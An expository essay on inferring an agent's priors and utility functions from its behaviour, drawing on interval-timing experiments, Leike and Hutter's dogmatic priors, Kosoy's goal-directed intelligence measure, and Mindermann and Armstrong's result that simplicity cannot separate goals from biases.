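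Experimenters, unlike economists who study markets, can set both the prior and the costs. In *Internal Representations of Temporal Statistics and Feedback Calibrate Motor-Sensory Interval Timing* (2012), Acerbi, Wolpert and Vijayakumar asked people to reproduce time intervals drawn from distributions that ranged from uniform to highly skewed or two-peaked. They also varied how the feedback depended on participants' errors.

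But the experimenter still doesn't know what the participants have learned. Someone who responds at 750 milliseconds in version A may have learned how common long intervals are and how large the penalty is for misjudging them. Or they may have found by trial and error that responding at 750 scores well after that kind of impression, without learning the frequencies or penalties.

### Switching between equivalent tasks

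Sohn and Jazayeri (2021), in *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, found a way to test which of these things people do. They call prior-cost pairs with the same optimal responses *metamers*, a word vision scientists use for physically different lights that look the same colour. They switched people from one such pair to another and examined whether the switch affected their responses.

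Suppose we switch you from version A to version B without telling you, once your responses in A have stabilised. If you have learned only which response works best after each impression, you have no reason to change anything, because the same responses are still best. If you have learned the frequencies and the penalties separately, you have to revise both, and you may revise one faster than the other.

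| What you have learned since the switch | Weight on long intervals, relative to short ones | Response if the impression fits both equally well |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | $1\times 3=3$ | 750 ms |
| Only that long intervals are more common | $3\times 3=9$ | 780 ms |
| Only that the penalties are now equal | $1\times 1=1$ | 700 ms |
| Both | $3\times 1=3$ | 750 ms |

Your settled responses are the same before and after the switch because they depend only on the product, which hasn't changed. While you are still learning, your estimate of the product is wrong, and so are your responses. The direction of the error shows whether you learned about the frequencies or the penalties first. If the betting program that estimated the chance of rain revised that estimate and its value for money at different speeds, we could use a similar switch to distinguish it from the program that stored only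 the product.

Sohn and Jazayeri tested people on interval timing and on *visuomotor rotation*. In a typical rotation task, people move a cursor to a target and have to learn to compensate for a rotation of the cursor's path relative to the hand's. The timing results supported the theory that people learn priors and costs and combine them as a Bayesian would, but the rotation results did not. So even if people's settled responses in a task look Bayesian, we can't assume they have learned a separate prior and cost function.

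A temporary error after the switch is more informative than the absence of one. If you revised your estimates of the frequencies and penalties at about the same speed, the two changes would nearly cancel throughout. Halfway through, you might think that 62.5% of intervals were long and that errors on them were penalised twice as heavily as errors on short ones. You would then respond at 754 milliseconds, which a researcher could hardly distinguish from 750. A researcher who sees no temporary error therefore can't be sure that you learned only which responses work.

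Even a clear temporary error doesn't show how common you think long intervals are. You could respond the same way throughout as someone whose odds on a long interval are always twice yours but who minds errors on long intervals half as much, just as Rosa and Dan kept betting alike after every forecast. We can rule this person out if we assume that people eventually learn how often each interval occurs, much as we had to assume that Rosa knew how often to expect each forecast.

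## Preferring the simplest pair of prior and utility

Suppose Nadia takes her fishing boat out only when the date is a prime number. Perhaps she values going to sea on prime dates and staying in port on the others. Or perhaps she just wants fish, but believes that if she breaks the pattern, a curse will keep her nets empty for the rest of her life. Either way, her policy is the best one given her values and beliefs.

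Any policy maximises expected utility for some prior and utility function. If the policy never randomises, we can give a history utility 1 when the agent has always done what the policy prescribes, and 0 otherwise. Following the policy is then optimal whatever the agent believes. If the policy does randomise, we can give every history the same utility, which makes all policies optimal. So if we only know that an agent maximises expected utility for some such pair, we can't rule out any policy.

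These stories about Nadia seem contrived because each has to include her whole timetable, either in her wishes or in the curse. We might therefore try to separate beliefs from utilities by choosing the simplest pair that fits her behaviour.

### A prior that makes almost any policy optimal

Leike and Hutter show how to build Nadia's curse into a universal mixture, the very wide kind of prior that AIXI uses. Let $\xi$ be any such mixture and $\pi$ any policy that a program can compute. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and we scale their discounted total so that it does too. Now define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. After the first departure, every reward is 0 forever. For a small positive number $\varepsilon$, the new prior is

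$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

This still gives some weight to every environment that $\xi$ covers, so it is a universal mixture as well. (The weights needn't add up to one, because only their ratio matters here.)

While the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ predict the same observations, so nothing it sees can change their relative weights, and it keeps giving $\nu$ a probability of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, or 99% if $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. If it departs from $\pi$, it expects no reward under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so its overall expected reward is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$. The agent will therefore follow $\pi$ as long as it expects a reward of more than $\varepsilon$ from doing so.

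Suppose the agent earns 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly, and the policy $\pi$ gets only every third digit right. Guessing at random would earn more, but this *dogmatic prior* keeps the agent from trying it. Even an observer who knew the agent's utility function exactly, and knew that its prior was a universal mixture, could not rule out such a policy.

Leike and Hutter also construct an *indifference prior* for an agent that cares only about its first $m$ steps. The agent in effect believes that something replaces its first $m$ actions with random ones before the world responds to them. Its choices therefore can't affect anything it cares about, so every policy is optimal.

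They calculate how many bits each of these priors adds to the description of an ordinary one. Apart from a constant, the dogmatic prior adds about the length of the shortest program for $\pi$, plus a few bits for $\varepsilon$. A preference for short descriptions therefore counts against it when the policy is complicated. But the indifference prior adds only the bits needed to write down $m$, at most about 20 for a million steps.

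We could exclude the indifference prior by also requiring a short translation in the other direction, because ordinary programs become $m$ bits longer in the programming language that defines that prior. This requirement does little to exclude the dogmatic prior, where the reverse translation takes only 7 bits if $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. Leike and Hutter also point out that we would still have to choose a starting language.

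### Simple rivals survive

The usual measure of simplicity is *Kolmogorov complexity*, $K(x)$, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs $x$. To turn complexities into probabilities, one can halve the weight of an explanation for each extra bit.

Suppose we replace an agent's environment $\mu$ by $\mu'$ and its utility function $U$ by $U'=U\mu/\mu'$. If we have programs for $U$, $\mu$ and $\mu'$, we need only a few more instructions to calculate $U'$, so

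$$K(\mu',U')\le K(U)+K(\mu)+K(\mu')+c,$$

where $c$ covers those instructions. If $\mu'$ contains a curse that takes 10,000 bits to describe, the new pair may be much longer than the original. But if $\mu'$ only changes a coin's chance of heads from 0.5 to 0.6, the new pair may be just a few bits longer.

The new pair can also be shorter. Dan's beliefs and utilities predict the same bets as Rosa's but take fewer words to describe, because he treats both kinds of weather alike. A preference for simplicity therefore selects Dan's pair here, as Savage's assumption does, and is equally wrong about Rosa.

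Sometimes simplicity hardly favours either pair. Suppose someone will pay three times as much for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains as for one that pays a dollar if it stays dry. They may value a dollar equally in both kinds of weather and give rain a probability of 0.75, or give rain a probability of 0.5 and value a dollar three times as much when it rains. Which pair has the shorter description could depend on the programming language. Changing the language changes any complexity by at most a constant, but that constant can easily exceed the few bits that separate the pairs.

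Researchers have also used simplicity to ask whether we should describe something as an agent at all. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares describing a system as a "device", which maps inputs directly to outputs, with describing it as an "agent", using the function it optimises. The paper uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each kind of description given the system's behaviour, and illustrates this with an object that moves around a grid. If the object always took the shortest route to the same square, naming that square would be simpler than listing its moves from every starting point.

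*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether such methods can distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle, since we can generally interpret one system as an agent in many ways. Its earlier companion, *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), requires the beliefs we attribute to a system to change by Bayes' rule when it receives new information. This excludes some interpretations, but we can still redefine the prior and utility while keeping their product the same, because the new prior can also be updated by Bayes' rule.

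### Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence

The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed a stricter test: a pair of prior and utility function explains a policy well only if the pair is much simpler than the policy. She had to find a suitable measure of complexity, because no pair seemed able to pass the test if complexity meant description length alone. Given programs for the prior and the utility function, we can describe the policy completely by adding the instruction "find the best policy for these", which takes only a few more bits. The policy could therefore never be much more complex than the pair.

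Kosoy's measure $C$ therefore also counts the computing time and memory needed to prepare a policy and to run it. She takes logarithms of the times, so that searching through all $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits counts about as much as storing one of them. She then adds up these quantities, using whatever weights we choose.

Let $\mu$ be the environment the agent believes in and $U$ its utility function. A policy $\pi$ has *goal-directed intelligence* of at least $g$ if we can find a pair $(\mu,U)$ such that every policy $\pi'$ with at least as much expected utility as $\pi$ satisfies

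$$C(\pi')\ge C(U)+D(\mu_0\,\|\,\mu)+g.$$

The term $D(\mu_0\|\mu)$ penalises unusual priors. The inequality applies to every policy that does as well as $\pi$, so an agent gets no credit for reaching its goal in a needlessly complicated way. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) restates the idea as finding the pair that maximises the gap between the complexity of the utility function and that of the simplest policy that does as well as $\pi$.

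Suppose an agent opens a safe that has 100 switches and only one correct setting. A short program can check a setting, but no method finds the correct one faster than trying them all. Any policy that reliably opens the safe must either store the setting or search for it, and either option adds about 100 to the policy's complexity.

| What the agent wants | Complexity of utility | Penalty for prior | Complexity of simplest policy that does as well | Gap $g$ |
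|---|---|---|---|---|
| The safe to be open | 20 | 10 | 120 | 90 |
| The switches to be in exactly this setting | 120 | 0 | 120 | 0 |

Putting the policy into the utility function gains nothing, because the utility function then becomes as complex as the policy. One commenter objected that we can always turn a policy into a reward function for following it by adding a small "wrapper", so the policy would never be much more complex than the reward function. Kosoy agreed that this was true of such contrived rewards, but said her measure rejected them for that reason. A policy scores well only if some other utility function explains it with far fewer bits.

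The penalty on the prior compares it with a reference prior $\mu_0$, which gives more weight to simpler environments. If the two priors give weights $w_i$ and $w^0_i$ to environment $i$, the penalty is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*

$$D(\mu_0\,\|\,\mu)=\sum_i w^0_i\log_2\frac{w^0_i}{w_i}.$$

For example, suppose $\mu_0$ gives each of two environments a weight of one half. A prior with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 costs 0.7 bits, and one with 0.999 and 0.001 costs 4. A prior that rules out either environment completely has an infinite penalty. (We can often split the same prior into environments in several ways, and Kosoy uses the split that gives the lowest penalty.)

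Kosoy says that putting the policy into the prior doesn't work either, but the formula as she wrote it doesn't seem to prevent this. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons at each step, following a long list generated by coin tosses. Its utility is its total reward, with a discount factor of 0.99. We can give it a prior that assigns probability $1-\delta$ to receiving a reward of 1 at every step until it departs from the list and nothing afterwards, and the remaining probability $\delta$ to $\mu_0$.

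The penalty for this prior is at most $\log_2(1/\delta)$, however long the list is. For $\delta = 2^{-20}$, about one in a million, that is 20 bits. But any policy that departs from the list within the first 1,380 steps has an expected loss greater than the most it could gain if $\mu_0$ were right. Every policy that does as well must therefore reproduce 1,380 coin tosses, which usually takes about 1,380 bits. The utility function is short, so the agent scores more than 1,000 for following a random list. The penalty grows when a prior neglects an environment that has weight in $\mu_0$, but not with the complexity of an environment the prior adds. Including the length of the program that describes the added environment in the penalty would fix this example.

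Kosoy later realised that her idea could work with description length alone, if $\mu_0$ is a universal mixture. No program can calculate such a mixture exactly, so a short program can no longer find the best policy, and getting closer to it may take longer and longer programs. If no program can match a policy's expected utility, she calls the policy "perfectly" goal-directed.

### Kosoy's conjecture

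Kosoy conjectured that intelligent agents have well-defined priors and utility functions, and contrasted this with Armstrong's view that behaviour alone can't reveal preferences. Suppose a policy scores at least $g$ with the pair $(\mu,U)$ and also with another pair $(\tilde\mu,\tilde U)$. According to the conjecture, if $g$ is large enough, the best policy for the second pair comes within $\varepsilon$ of the highest expected utility possible under the first. How large $g$ must be can depend on $\varepsilon$ and on the first pair.

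Even if this were true, the two pairs could be quite different. A redefinition leaves the best policy unchanged, so it always passes this test. A commenter similarly objected that the conjecture didn't show we could infer an agent's utility function, because two utility functions can have the same best policy.

Kosoy replied that she wanted to produce behaviour that optimises the utility function, not necessarily to recover the function itself. One way to do this would be to watch an agent with limited computing power and work out what it would do with more. The product of probability and utility is enough for this if the helper keeps the agent's prior, but not if the helper knows more than the agent, as Rosa and Dan's adviser did. Kosoy added that she thought her formal statement of the conjecture was false, though another version might work.

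### When the agent may be irrational

So far, we have assumed that the agent chooses well given its beliefs. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), drop this assumption. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer knows the environment and the person's complete policy $\pi$, and looks for pairs $(p, R)$ with $p(R)=\pi$.

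Without further assumptions, any reward function fits, because the planner might ignore the reward and produce the same policy whatever it is. This makes it hard to help the person. Suppose you have to give someone tea or coffee, and each may be worth anything from −1 to 1 to them. If you choose tea, they could end up 2 units worse off than with coffee. If you toss a coin, their expected loss could still be 1. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a general theorem that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017: whatever policy the helper follows, some reward function makes the loss at least half the largest possible.

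Preferring the simplest pair doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that every evening Sam sets his alarm for 6 a.m. so that he can go running, but he always turns it off when it rings. Most people would say he wants to be fit but is weak-willed when he is tired. Other descriptions also fit everything he does.

| What Sam wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| Nothing | He follows his routine whatever he wants |
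| To do exactly what he does at each moment | He takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| To avoid doing what he does at each moment | He takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| The opposite of what most people would say | He plans as most people would say, but for the opposite of his goals |

Mindermann and Armstrong prove that the descriptions in the top three rows are always among the simplest. If a planner and reward function fit Sam's policy, running the planner on the reward function produces that policy, so the policy can't be much more complex than the pair. A few more instructions turn the policy into any of the three descriptions. Each description is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest pair, as long as the programming language can express these steps briefly.

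They also prove that the description in the bottom row has about the same complexity as the ordinary one, because it only adds two minus signs. In physics, adding two minus signs that cancel would do no harm, because the predictions would stay the same. But here, a helper who believed the bottom row would try to give Sam the opposite of what he wants.

They don't prove that the ordinary description is much more complex than the simplest ones, but they give several reasons to expect it. One is that the ordinary description has to contain details of Sam's biases. In one experiment, people's offers for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable planner would have to reproduce such differences. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and nobody has found a simple method for separating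 goals from biases.

One critic replied that these reasons show that the ordinary description is complex, but not that a simpler one exists. Perhaps the shortest program for Sam's policy calculates what he wants and then applies his biases. The three strange descriptions would then be slightly longer, because they would have to contain that program. Armstrong answered that the ordinary description also includes how far each of Sam's actions falls short of his goals. Unless there is an easy way to calculate this from his policy, the description must contain more information than the policy does, and nobody has found such a way yet.

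The critic is right that this doesn't settle the matter. Even if the ordinary description were the shortest, it would be shorter by only a few bits, and a different language could reverse the order. Watching Sam could never widen the gap, because the other descriptions also predict everything he does.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Mindermann and Armstrong show that saying Sam wants nothing remains one of the simplest ways to describe him even when computing time counts too, because running his planner takes about as long as running his policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three strange descriptions, but a description that uses one of them for some of Sam's actions and another for the rest could still meet the requirement.

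Kosoy's measure would rule out all four descriptions in the table. If Sam wants nothing, the simplest possible policy does as well as his. If he wants to do exactly what he does, his utility function is as complex as his policy. If he usually acts against his goals, many simple policies would do better. But the measure rules out these descriptions only because it favours goals that the agent pursues well, which is already an assumption about how rational Sam is.

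Mindermann and Armstrong call such assumptions *normative*. They ask for a small set that describes which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational behaviour, so that we could infer the rest with enough data. They don't provide a complete set, but one candidate is that people usually choose better options more often. They consider this too strong by itself because people make systematic mistakes, but a method could start from it and then adjust the planner to fit what someone does.

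A commenter suggested excluding the strange descriptions by believing Sam when he says he wishes he had gone running. Armstrong replied that speaking is also behaviour, so we need an assumption about when people's statements reveal what they want. A Sam who wants nothing could say the same words out of habit. People often agree about whether someone like Sam is being irrational, and Mindermann and Armstrong take this as evidence that people share assumptions of this kind.

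Rosa's case is different because we know that she maximises expected utility. In Mindermann and Armstrong's terms, her planner finds the best policy given her prior, and the prior is the only unknown part of the planner. This rules out the possibility that she ignores her goals or works against them, but both her real beliefs and Dan's remain possible. We could learn which she holds from a bet on something in which she has no stake. No such bet would help with Sam, because we know the environment and can assume that he does too. Mindermann and Armstrong point out that we may be unable to separate his goals from his mistakes even if we see how he behaves in many other environments.
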